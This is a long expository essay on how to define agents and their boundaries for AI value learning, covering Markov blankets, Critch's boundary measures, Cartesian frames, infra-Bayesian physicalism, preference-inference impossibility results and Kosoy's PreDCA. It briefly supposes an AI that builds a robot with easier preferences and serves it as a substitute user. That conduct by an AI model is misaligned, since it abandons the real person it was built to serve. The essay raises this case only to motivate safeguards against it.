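1. A system is an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues take these conditions largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and others.
2. Before checking any of the conditions, an observer has to choose something that the system itself doesn't dictate.
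3. So a finding that a system is or isn't an agent holds only relative to those choices.

Most of the argument concerns the second step. For the boundary, Abel and colleagues repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, an observer could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and random number generator, or around only the last few layers, so that the earlier layers belong to the environment. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that the best policy for a program can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

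An observer needs a list of causal variables to decide whether a system is the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. This difference seems obvious only because everyone pictures the same variables, and Kenton and colleagues say that the result of their test depends on which variables are listed.

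An observer can find a goal that fits any system's behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if it wanted 20°, and a rock behaves exactly as if it wanted to convince people that it was a rock. A reward function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help explain the system.

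Whether something adapts depends on which changes count. Suppose the typist orders tea when there is tea and coffee when there isn't, and has done so for twenty years. An observer who counts any response to circumstances will say she adapts, while one who looks for a change in the rule she follows will say she doesn't.

The second step is plausible, but the third shows less than it may seem to. Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, but they claim only that two plausible lists of variables disagree about the source of action in some cases. The verdict on whether something is an agent can also stay the same across frames when the conditions it meets do not. If a rock fails at least one condition in every reasonable frame, it is not an agent in any of them, even if the condition it fails varies. The typist may likewise count as an agent in every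 reasonable frame, even if the frames put her boundary in different places.

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that someone has to choose. Whether a train is moving depends on the reference point, but once someone picks the platform, the answer is a fact. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

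### Whether better predictions settle the matter

Some frames allow better predictions than others, which gives an observer a reason to prefer them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when doing so is useful for explaining and predicting it. Abel and colleagues suggest his proposal could become a rule for selecting frames, but they don't develop the idea.

The typist from earlier chooses coffee 88% of the time, and her keyboard swaps 20% of her orders. One observer treats her and the keyboard as a single agent, and another draws the boundary at the key she means to press. Her past orders fit both views equally well, but if a technician repairs the keyboard and tells both observers, only the second expects more coffee in the log. After another hundred orders, the evidence will typically favour the second observer's view by about a thousand to one.

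The objection has merit, because nobody chose that result. But accuracy alone would not select a frame with a typist in it. With unlimited computing power, a description of every atom in the room would predict the log at least as well without mentioning any agents. Dennett's approach favours talk of agents because it takes less calculation, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for easier calculation. Someone also has to decide what to predict. If kitchen staff only need to know how many coffees to make, and customers never change their keyboards, the staff lose nothing by drawing the boundary at the log.

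Value learning adds a further difficulty, because the frame that predicts best may misidentify whom the AI should serve. A model that treats the typist and her predictive-text software as one writer might predict her messages with less computation than a model that separates them, but it would also attribute the software's phrases to her. Prediction can therefore rule out bad frames without identifying the person. Once the designers have decided what they want to know and how much computation they will use to learn it, some boundaries are in fact better than others, but which ones are better depends on the designers' purpose.

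### Markov blankets

Several researchers have tried to draw the boundary mathematically, and the Markov blanket is the best-known tool for this. It rests on conditional independence. Two variables *x*₁ and *x*₂ are conditionally independent given a third, *x*₃, if

p(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *x*₃) = p(*x*₁ | *x*₃) · p(*x*₂ | *x*₃).

Anyone who knows *x*₃ then learns nothing more about *x*₁ from *x*₂. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about it from the rest. Judea Pearl introduced the idea for Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose arrows show how the probability of each variable depends on others. In such a graph, the blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children, and its children's other parents.

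Take four variables in the typist's room, each affecting only the next:

stock → notice → choice → logged word

Tea is in stock half the time, and a notice on her screen reports the stock correctly 90% of the time. She chooses coffee with probability 0.9 if the notice says there is no tea, and 0.2 if it says there is. An AI that hasn't seen the notice should expect her to choose coffee with probability 0.83 when tea has run out and 0.27 when it hasn't. But if the AI knows that the notice says "no tea", the probability is 0.9 whether or not there is tea. The blanket around her choice is the notice and the logged word, which look very much like an observation and an action.

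Small changes to the graph break the resemblance. If a fault in the keyboard also affects the logged word, the fault joins the blanket as the word's other parent, even though a loose wire isn't part of her skin. It joins because an AI that sees "coffee" in the log should think differently about her choice if it learns that the keyboard swaps orders. If the modeller adds the image on her retina between the notice and her choice, the image replaces the notice in the blanket, and the boundary moves inward although nothing in the room has moved. In the original graph, the notice also has a blanket, made up of the stock and her choice.

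A Markov blanket therefore gives a person's boundary only after someone has supplied the variables and said which of them lie inside the person. It also works poorly for people who move. If the variables describe small regions of the room, and the typist may stay at her desk or walk to the window, no fixed set of regions surrounds her in both cases.

Some theorists have nevertheless treated blankets as physical boundaries. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free-energy principle, which says that self-organising systems such as organisms must minimise a quantity called free energy to maintain a workable exchange with their surroundings. In a 2013 simulation, he let particles interact in a viscous fluid until they formed a blob. One can treat the electrochemical influences among the particles as a Bayesian network and look for a blanket in it. Friston presented the result as a sign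 of how boundaries might form at the origin of life. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses blankets to set criteria for where a mind ends, and concludes that a mind has several nested boundaries, some of which include objects outside the body.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that such work mistakes features of a model for features of the world. They separate "Pearl blankets", which are properties of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. Pearl blankets simplify calculations in statistics, but their usefulness there is no evidence that Friston blankets exist. Arguing that they do exist requires additional metaphysical premises, which then provide most of the support that the mathematics seemed to provide.

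The retina example supports their criticism, since adding a variable to the model moved the blanket. The criticism still allows that a blanket in a very good model might follow a real division, but someone would then have to defend the model, especially its choice of variables, without appealing to the blanket.

### Measuring what leaks across

Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, proposed in 2022 a definition of boundaries for living systems that allows for change over time and for imperfect separation. His examples include cell membranes, fences and national borders. He divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

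- *V*, the inside, which he calls the viscera;
- *P*, the passive part of the boundary, which the surroundings mostly control and which serves as perception;
- *A*, the active part of the boundary, which the inside mostly controls and which serves as action;
- *E*, the environment.

For the typist, *P* might be the light on her retinas and *A* the state of her muscles. In a perfect boundary, *E* affects *V* and *A* only by way of *P*, and *V* affects *E* and *P* only by way of *A*. Critch measures departures from this ideal with mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

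infiltration = Agg_t I( V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

exfiltration = Agg_t I( P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t )

Infiltration is how much the environment helps predict her next inside state and actions, once her present inside and boundary are known. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. "Agg" combines these amounts over time, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Critch also requires that the inside and the boundary together make decisions that keep the arrangement going, as an organism does by staying alive.

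Suppose everything inside the typist and on her screen would lead her to choose tea, but someone has fitted her with an electrode that receives a random signal, equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee". One time in ten, the electrode replaces her choice with the signal. Infiltration is about 0.05 bits per choice. If the electrode replaced her choice every time, infiltration would be 1 bit per choice.

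But the measure can miss serious interference. If the signal is always "coffee", it carries no information, so infiltration is zero even if the electrode overrides every choice she makes. To detect the electrode, someone would have to change the signal and watch what she does, which is the sort of intervention Kenton and colleagues rely on. A false notice on her screen also scores zero because it reaches her through her eyes, so a rule against infiltration would not stop an AI from lying to her.

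An AI could use Critch's measure to score any proposed division of the world and search for divisions that leak little. But if it counts the entire world as the inside, there is no environment left and nothing can leak. The typist, her office and the company that employs her might all score fairly well. So the AI can use the measure to eliminate candidates, but not to choose between a person and something larger that contains her.

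*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which builds on Critch's work, considers an AI that respects the boundaries of everyone who matters morally. It leaves open how the AI would detect those boundaries. One suggestion is causal discovery, which means inferring from data and experiments which variables affect others. A member of the research group behind *Discovering Agents* apparently thought this might be possible.

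### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, published in 2020, are a way to describe what an agent could do under a given division of the world. A frame consists of a set *A* of choices for the agent, a set *E* of choices for the environment, and a rule that assigns a complete possible world to each pair. It is a matrix, with a row for each of the agent's choices and a column for each of the environment's. In this frame for the typist, the cells show which drink arrives:

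| | Normal wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| She presses the left key | Tea | Coffee |
| She presses the right key | Coffee | Tea |

An agent can ensure something if it is true throughout some row, and can prevent it if it is false throughout some row. An agent controls whatever it can both ensure and prevent. The typist controls which key she presses, because she presses the left key in every world in the top row and in no world in the bottom row. She doesn't control the drink, because each row contains both tea and coffee.

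If she can see the wiring before she presses a key, the frame needs two more rows. In one, she presses the left key when the wiring is normal and the right key when it is swapped, so she always gets tea. In the other, she does the opposite and always gets coffee, so she now controls the drink. Garrabrant would also say that she can observe the wiring, because for any two of her rows there is a row that matches the first when the wiring is normal and the second when it is swapped.

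A person cannot both control and observe the same thing in one frame, provided that the environment has at least one choice. If she could both control and observe the wiring, she would have a row that made it normal whenever it was swapped and swapped whenever it was normal, which is impossible. The framework therefore sharply distinguishes a person's inputs from her outputs without referring to eyes or hands.

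The matrix doesn't determine who the agent is. Someone could count the technician as part of the typist, so that the joint agent chooses both the key and the wiring and can always get tea. Someone could also swap the matrix's rows and columns, treating the wiring as the agent and the typist as its environment. Garrabrant defines operations for moving between frames, but doesn't single out one as correct. A Cartesian frame describes a boundary that someone has already chosen, and shows what follows from the choice.

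### Reading a machine as an agent

Biehl and Virgo also take the boundary as given. They ask whether a machine's states and outputs fit some set of beliefs and some goal, and they acknowledge that picking a machine out of a whole universe is a separate task. Unlike Dennett's approach, their test requires only that the beliefs and goal be consistent with how the machine works, not that they improve anyone's predictions.

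Consider a machine that orders the typist's drinks. After a notice that says "tea" it enters state 1 and orders tea. After a notice that says "coffee" it enters state 2 and orders coffee. Each morning the kitchen stocks one of the two drinks, with equal probability. At least two interpretations are consistent with this machine:

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| How often the notice is right | 90% | 10% |
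| What state 1 means | There is a 90% chance of tea | There is a 10% chance of tea |
| The goal | To order the drink in stock | To order the drink that is missing |
| Best order in state 1 | Tea | Tea |

The second set of beliefs may be an absurd description of the kitchen, but that doesn't disqualify it. The machine also never needs to receive the reward that the interpretation assigns to it. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as believing that it influences the world.

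For this reason they define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation. Whether an interpretation fits is a fact about the machine that anyone who knows how it works can check. But when two interpretations fit, their definition doesn't determine which goal the machine has. This would matter a great deal to a value learner, because the two goals in this example are opposites.

### Worlds in which any boundary can move

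A more radical argument is that no boundary is special at the lowest level of physics. It relies on cellular automata, grids of cells that all update together according to one rule. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. Any finite region therefore has an exact boundary, the ring of cells around it, through which every outside influence must pass.

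*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses this locality to define an agent inside such a world. If the boundary of a simulated machine coincides with its inputs and outputs, the machine is formally equivalent to a policy that interacts with a partly hidden environment. But the rule gives every region a boundary ring of cells, including half of the machine or an empty patch beside it, so someone still has to pick the region.

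In *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, Janzing (2010) asked what a world would be like if the line between a controller and the thing it controls could go anywhere. He considers an experiment in which a computer directs laser pulses at a few trapped ions. A physicist can treat the computer and laser as controllers of the ions, or treat the computer, laser and ions as one system that follows the laws of physics. In the second description, controlling the ions means arranging their surroundings suitably and then waiting. Janzing calls an automaton physically universal if every possible change to the contents of every finite region can be made this way.

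Most familiar automata fail the test. In the Game of Life, a lone live cell dies without leaving a trace, so nothing outside the region can respond to it. An automaton based on colliding billiard balls allows walls that nothing can alter or pass through. *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Schaeffer, 2014) presents one that passes. Its particles travel diagonally and affect one another only when exactly three of them share a two-by-two block. The contents of any square soon drift out in four clouds. Particles placed outside the square can intercept the clouds, compute what the square held and what the desired result is, and send back particles that assemble that result.

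In a physically universal world, a skin or a skull is only a pattern of particles, which a suitable arrangement of particles elsewhere could read, rewrite or dissolve. The same rule applies to an agent's cells and to all others. On this argument, if our own universe is physically universal, its laws don't favour any boundary between a person and her surroundings, so a theory of agency should give consistent answers wherever we draw it.

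Aaronson, in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, a blog post about his student Schaeffer's result, says that he doesn't know whether the premise holds for our universe, and that the slightest noise would ruin Schaeffer's construction. Janzing (2018), in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, found a limit on control that applies to people. Suppose someone can specify a control device only roughly, by how many cells of each kind its large parts contain. Moving the device one cell to the right barely changes those numbers, so the moved device should still do its job at the original spot. But the rule is the same everywhere, so the moved device will do its job one cell to the right instead. Precise control of single cells therefore requires a controller that is itself specified cell by cell, at least on this definition of "roughly".

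Even if the premise is true, it shows only that the laws of physics don't define the boundary. They don't define the edge of a whirlpool either, but sailors can still find it. In a physically universal world, some arrangement could dissolve a typist's skull particle by particle, but nobody has set one up in her office, and her skull keeps most things out. An automaton with impenetrable walls has boundaries that its rule preserves forever, but anything behind such a wall can't sense or affect what is outside. A person's boundary has to let light in and words out, so the possibility of other things getting through is a poor reason to deny that she has one.

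## Which computations are agents, and what they want

Kosoy proposes looking for the typist among the computations that the universe carries out, which removes the need to find a physical boundary around the typist. On this view, a person is a program that happens to run on a brain. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism, is a theory that specifies which programs are running. A numerical score then measures how much of an agent each program is and what it wants.

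### Hypotheses with no point of view

AIXI's hypotheses predict what one machine will see, which makes some absurd hypotheses look reasonable. In an example from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, someone is about to throw a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might wonder whether the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, will double once every pixel is black. AIXI's hypotheses already contain the pixels, so adding this exception takes only a few more bits, and AIXI would give it noticeable weight. A physicist would give it practically none, because the camera is one arrangement of atoms among countless others, and a law of nature that singled it out would be extremely long.

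The pixels get into the hypotheses through bridge rules, which translate between physical quantities and an agent's observations and actions. Kosoy and Appel drop these rules. In their theory, a hypothesis describes the whole universe from a bird's-eye view, with the AI as one part of it. The AI knows its own source code, Kosoy explained in an interview with Filan, so it connects this description to its evidence by searching the described universe for places where that code is running. The AI should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere in a universe, the AI can more or less ignore that hypothesis.

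This also affects the argument that distant beings could feed a predictor false data. Kosoy and Appel think such beings would make the predictor favor the hypothesis that it is in their simulation by giving that hypothesis simpler bridge rules than the real world has. Without bridge rules, the beings would lose that advantage.

### When a program is running

An AI that searches for its own code, or for the typist's, needs a rule for deciding whether the universe runs a given program. Under the rule used here, a program is running if the world would have been different had the program's output been different. To apply this rule, the AI must consider outputs that are mathematically impossible. Each hypothesis therefore covers both the physical world and the "computational universe", a complete list of what every program outputs, and most such lists contain errors.

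*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates the rule with the product 7 × 9. If every list of outputs consistent with a given history of the physical world gives 63, the world has run the computation. If one list gives 16 and another 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

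The bridge transform is the mathematical operation that applies this rule. It takes a joint hypothesis about programs and physics and works out which facts about programs the physical world settles. Suppose the only program is the typist's choice, which outputs "tea" or "coffee", and the only physical fact is which drink is on her desk. On one hypothesis, the kitchen brings whatever she chooses. The transform checks whether her output could change while the drink stayed the same. If the drink is tea, her output couldn't be "coffee" under this hypothesis. The tea therefore settles what she chose, so by this rule her program is running.

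Under another hypothesis, the kitchen brings tea whatever she chooses. Either output is then consistent with tea on the desk, so nothing in this tiny world shows that her program is running.

The transform doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. An AI that was certain the typist would choose tea would rule out "coffee" even where the kitchen ignores her, so the transform would count her program as running there too. Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program counts as running all the time. Infra-Bayesianism, which she and Appel developed earlier, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set. Using a set lets the AI leave a program's output open without assigning probabilities to the possible outputs.

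Kosoy and Appel also define values over computations. What an agent wants depends on which computations the world runs and what they output, not directly on particles or fields. The loneliness of the typist's aunt would presumably be a fact about computations in her brain, whether or not the typist observes it. Because all agents' values are about computations, we can ask whether the typist and the AI want the same thing. That question was hard even to state when each agent's utility depended on its own observations.

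*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* accepts that it makes no difference in itself whether a person runs in a human brain or on a supercomputer under Siberia. Some people will find this unacceptable. If the typist wants a real garden and would feel cheated by a perfect simulation, the theory can account for that preference only if something in the computations distinguishes the real garden from the simulated one.

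### Fates worse than death

The original theory also put a strange constraint on values, called the monotonicity principle, under which an agent could never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. Kosoy gave the example of a selfish agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. For this agent, having neither experience must be the worst outcome and having both must be the best, so it can't prefer to avoid the green room. More generally, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding another world can never make an outcome worse, however miserable that world's inhabitants are.

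People aren't like this. A typist who would rather be unconscious than awake during surgery prefers that some of her experiences not happen. When a reader asked how the theory could model people who can imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know.

The constraint comes from the bridge transform. When the kitchen ignores the typist, the original transform allows both that her program is running and that it isn't. In general, it never rules out that more programs are running than the physics requires. An infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case, so if it disliked some computation, it would have to assume that the computation was running whatever it did, and the dislike could never affect its actions.

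*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduces a "conservative" bridge transform to fix this. It starts from the possibilities in which the world determines no more facts about programs than the hypothesis requires. When the kitchen ignores the typist, the computation of her choice counts as not running under the conservative transform, so an agent could now value that. Kosoy now regards the monotonicity problem as solved, apparently satisfactorily. The new definition allows agents to dislike computations, but no proof about the transform could show whether real human values fit the theory.

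### A scream and the person who screams

In a critique of Kosoy's proposal, Martín Soto objected that the rule finds outputs that the world has information about, which is a larger class than the outputs of running programs. In one of his examples, one program looks for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and another looks for a model of the theory, which would prove that there is no contradiction, so at most one of them can succeed. An AI that understands mathematics takes this into account, so when it considers a different output for one program, it must also consider a different output for the other. If the universe runs only one of them, the rule will still count both as running.

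Soto extended the example from mathematics to people, where the problem matters much more. Suppose a program simulates a person in a room who gets an electric shock if a computer there finds a contradiction. The program outputs whether the person screamed. Someone could learn the same thing by running only the search for a model, since finding one would show that there is no contradiction and therefore no scream. Soto asked whether that search would bring the person into existence under Kosoy's rule.

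Kosoy answered that it wouldn't, because a person in a room involves many more computations than the one that determines the scream. The person has an output at every moment, including whatever she mutters while she waits. The search for a model determines only one bit, so the bridge transform won't count the person as running. Soto accepted this answer.

The rule can't tell apart programs that give the same outputs, and Kosoy treats this as correct. In her view, a program that does exactly what an uploaded human would do is that human. A model of the typist detailed enough to determine everything she would say and think would therefore be the typist, even if it ran inside the AI. Under the theory, there is also no definite number of copies of a program in a universe. Soto expected this to clash with the intuitions of the people whose values the AI is meant to learn, many of whom would say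 that two people being in pain is worse than one.

### What a complete policy leaves open

If the AI has found the typist's program, it knows her whole policy but not what she wants. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) represents a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The AI sees only the resulting policy.

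Suppose that the typist orders coffee late every evening and sleeps badly. All of these accounts fit everything she does:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To sleep well, mostly | Sensibly, except when something tempting is near |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores what she wants |
| To sleep badly, and the opposite of everything else in the top row | By choosing as the person in the top row would if her wants were reversed |

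Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is that a planner can output the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

A preference for simple explanations usually lets learning succeed despite results of this kind, but here it makes the problem worse. A planner and a reward function together produce the policy, so a description of the pair can't be much shorter than a description of the policy. The accounts in the middle two rows are barely longer than that minimum because they add only a few words to the policy. The plausible account in the top row takes more information because it must also specify where the typist's wants end and her weaknesses begin. The reversed account in the bottom row is the plausible one with two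 signs flipped, so the two are almost equally simple.

They also calculate how badly an AI could do. Its regret is the difference between the reward it earns for the person and the most it could have earned. For any reward function *R* and its reverse −*R*, the regrets of a policy π add up to a fixed amount:

Reg(π, *R*) + Reg(π, −*R*) = V*(*R*) + V*(−*R*)

V* is the highest reward any policy can earn. When the regrets under *R* and −*R* are added, the policy's own reward cancels out, because whatever it earns under *R* it loses under −*R*. At least one of the two regrets must then be at least half their total. For example, coffee might be worth +1 or −1 to the typist, with the opposite value for no coffee. An AI that brings coffee risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 either way, and no policy can guarantee less. Knowing the typist's policy doesn't help,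 since both reward functions are compatible with it.

The published version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, notes that watching someone in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, unlike the familiar ones in inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add a normative assumption, meaning one about the reward function or the planner that no observation could supply.

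### Scoring a program as an agent

Kosoy's agency measure can be read as such an assumption. It says that a program probably wants whatever it is unusually good at getting, provided that the goal is simple to describe. For an agent *G* and a utility function *U*, she defines

g(*G* | *U*) = −log₂ Pr[ a random policy does at least as well by *U* as *G*'s own policy ].

The agency score is g(*G* | *U*) − K(*U*), where K(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*.

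Suppose a technician rewires the typist's two keys at random every night for ten nights, and tells her each morning which key now orders tea. She gets tea every time. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten keypresses does this, so g is 10. If describing the standard of getting tea takes 4 bits, the score is 6.

A candidate agent in this scheme is a program together with its boundary, so the score can also be used to compare boundaries. If the keyboard garbles two of the ten orders, the typist and her keyboard together get eight teas. Of the 1,024 sequences, 56 get at least eight, which gives a g of about 4.2 and a score of 0.2. The score is higher when the boundary is drawn at the key she presses, which is the right place for it.

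The measure also rules out two of the odd accounts of the coffee drinker. If she wants nothing, every policy does equally well, so g is zero and the score is negative. If she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, nearly every policy does at least as well as hers, so g is close to zero. The remaining account is that she wants to do exactly what she does.

### The utility function that rewards only the actual policy

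Every agent perfectly maximises a contrived utility function that is 1 if the agent follows its actual policy exactly and 0 otherwise. Kosoy argues that such a function has to contain a description of the whole policy, so its complexity cancels the credit for maximising it.

This works for the ten keypresses. The wiring was random, so her sequence of keys has no pattern and takes about 10 bits to write down. The contrived function has a g of 10 and a complexity of about 10, so its score is near zero. Kosoy suggested making the probability of each utility function proportional to 2 to the power of its score. The AI would then consider the typist about 64 times as likely to want tea as to want to press exactly those keys.

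But a reader of a summary of the proposal noticed that the reply depends on how the random policies are chosen. Suppose they are drawn uniformly, so every sequence is equally likely, and the wiring now stays fixed. Over 1,000 mornings, the typist repeatedly orders tea four times and then coffee once. Her policy takes perhaps 20 bits to describe, but a random sequence has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching it.

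| Utility function | g | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much tea as possible | 283 | 4 | 279 |
| Exactly this sequence of orders | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

The contrived function gets a much better score. An AI that trusted this score would conclude that the typist wants to do exactly what she already does, and it could never improve on her choices.

The same thing happens with a whole person. A policy must specify an action for every possible history, and after only 47 yes-or-no observations there are more than 100 trillion histories, which is more than the number of connections in a brain. With a uniform distribution, g therefore grows far larger than the number of bits needed to describe the person, so the contrived function always wins eventually.

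A simplicity prior removes this advantage. If the random policies come from randomly chosen programs, a policy that takes 20 bits to describe turns up with a probability of roughly 1 in 2²⁰. The contrived function's g drops from 1,000 to about 20, and its score drops to about zero. In 2023 Kosoy gave a version of the measure with simplicity built in:

g₀(π) = sup over *U* of ( min K(π′) − K(*U*) )

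The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by *U*. Under the contrived standard, only π itself does as well, so the first term is K(π). The second term is about the same, so the difference is about zero.

The typist's taste for tea also scores low by this standard. The policy "always order tea" gets more tea than she does and takes perhaps 5 bits to describe, so her score for wanting tea is at most about 1. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency, and ordering drinks by habit needs very few. A high score requires a goal that is easy to state and hard to achieve, such as winning at chess. For the same reason, a broken keyboard that always sends "tea" scores close to zero, whereas it scored above the typist on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

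Another reader pointed out that the simplicity prior has its own drawback. A program that searches through every possible continuation of a chess game can be very short, and with enough time it would play better than any champion. The champion therefore gets a low score, because a short program does at least as well. Kosoy agreed, and expects this version to be only a toy model. A realistic one would need a measure of complexity that also takes computing time into account, so that a search taking longer than the age of the universe no longer counts as simple.

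### How exactly the score fixes a goal

Even without contrived utility functions, several ordinary ones might fit an agent equally well. Kosoy conjectured in 2023 that this ambiguity is small for a perfect agent, but she has since marked the conjecture as false in its original form. She had proposed that if the same policy is AIXI's best policy for two utility functions, then around any possible history one function is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

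A reader asked what happens if someone slightly changes a utility function for a situation the agent never reaches, such as a bizarre position in a game of Go. Kosoy saw that such a change refutes the conjecture. Take an agent that never chooses some action, and alter its utility function so that everything after that action is worth zero, the lowest possible value. The agent's policy is still the best one, but the two functions differ on everything that would follow the action. Similarly, if the typist's behaviour shows only that she preferred one career to another, it can't reveal how much she would have enjoyed the one she rejected. Kosoy thinks other versions of the conjecture may be true. She has also described her formula for the probability of each utility function as a best guess after thinking briefly, and said she would trust it much more if it led to theorems.

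People are far from perfect agents, which adds to the ambiguity. Kosoy suspects that an arbitrary choice or a cautious average could deal with it. That may be optimistic for someone like the late-night coffee drinker, who is very good at getting coffee and poor at getting sleep, so a score based on success would suggest that she wants coffee more. Other parts of her policy might suggest that she wants sleep more, for example if she asks her doctor about insomnia or would gladly give up coffee after a week without it, but the AI would have to weigh them correctly.

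Some critics object that people have no utility functions. Kosoy replies that astronomers make good use of the sun's centre of mass even though nobody can specify exactly which particles belong to the sun. Anyone who asks whether an AI is safe or good already assumes that people have values, at least approximately, so she thinks it reasonable to start with the simplest model of those values and complicate it only if it fails.

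Kosoy also wants the AI to pursue a person's goals much better than the person can, which she calls superimitation. But the AI could infer a utility function almost exactly only from a nearly perfect agent, who wouldn't need its help. With an ordinary person, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater skill. The AI therefore needs some advantage over the person, and Kosoy's preferred candidate is more computing power, which would let it run calculations that the person couldn't. One of her goals for future work is to prove that an agent would do better in the long run with such a helper than alone.

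## Singling out the user by causal nearness

If the agency measure works, an AI can use it to find every agent in a hypothesis and estimate what each one wants. It still needs a reason to serve the typist and not the colleague or the kitchen staff. Kosoy identifies the user by their causal relationship to the AI, as someone who could have prevented the AI from existing and who exchanges information with it more quickly and completely than anyone else.

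Kosoy outlined this idea in 2022 as PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* it became Physicalist Superimitation, and she has since renamed it Computational Superimitation (COSI). The design changed a good deal between the first two names:

| | PreDCA, as first outlined | Physicalist Superimitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI serves | All the humans who could have prevented it, with their goals combined | One user |
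| How it finds them | A test for precursors, then a classifier | A short causal loop between the user and the AI |
| Which hypotheses it discards | Those with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI | Those with no user or several |

### Agents that could have prevented the AI

An agent H is a precursor of the AI on a given hypothesis if H could have followed a policy under which the AI's source code would never have run. The typist is a precursor if she pressed the button that started the AI, since she could have left it alone. A cat that could have gnawed through the power cable is also a precursor, as are distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. A precursor need not have intended to create the AI, or even have known about it.

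The test excludes any agent whose existence depends on what the AI does. Without the test, Kosoy notes, the AI could create a new agent and make it the nominal user. For example, an AI that had trouble satisfying the typist might build a robot that prefers blank pages and serve the robot instead. The robot is not a precursor, even if it is close to the AI.

In the original PreDCA, a classifier would then sort the precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. It should label humans benign, and animals and earlier AIs irrelevant. Malign precursors would be beings who run a simulation to deceive the AI, and the AI would discard any hypothesis that contained one. Kosoy suggested that the classifier could use each agent's agency score and computing power, and a rough model of the human brain. She had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because that would require knowledge from outside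 computer science.

The AI would then combine the utility functions of the benign precursors. There would still be many of them, because even a Stone Age ancestor of the user could have prevented the AI from existing by having no children, so the AI would have to include his utility function too. Kosoy remarked that it can be useful to assist the user specifically, rather than every human who ever lived and perhaps some hominids.

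### When the AI's creation is already settled

Kosoy herself pointed out a gap in the precursor test. To test the typist, the AI takes a hypothesis and changes the typist's behaviour in it. This works if the hypothesis leaves open whether she pressed the start button. But a more detailed hypothesis may already imply that she pressed it, so adding "she did not press it" produces a contradiction, and no world is left in which the AI could check whether its code runs.

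A reader thought such a creator should still pass, since the code wouldn't have run if she had acted otherwise. Kosoy replied that the mathematics doesn't give this commonsense answer. The usual infra-Bayesian counterfactual makes sense only for things to which a hypothesis assigns no probabilities. We can safely assume that a hypothesis assigns none to the AI's own future actions, but we can't safely assume the same about the creator's past actions.

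Kosoy considered several reasons why the gap might not matter. Hypotheses that settle whether the AI is created might be so long that the AI gives them little weight. Another kind of hypothesis might leave the AI's creation completely open, whatever the AI does. An infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case, which here is that it never exists. Its choices then make no difference, so it effectively ignores the hypothesis. Under a third, intermediate kind of hypothesis, the typist starts the AI because of how she expects it to behave. The test works for this kind, and Kosoy finds it plausible that the AI would be created this way.

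She repairs the test by applying it to coarser hypotheses, which make fewer claims and so allow more possibilities. The AI gathers the coarser versions of its hypothesis, weights them by simplicity, changes the typist's behaviour in this mixture and rescales the result. For the start button, a useful coarsening drops the claim that the typist pressed it but keeps the claim that the button starts the AI. Dropping both claims would not help, because leaving the button alone would no longer prevent the AI from starting.

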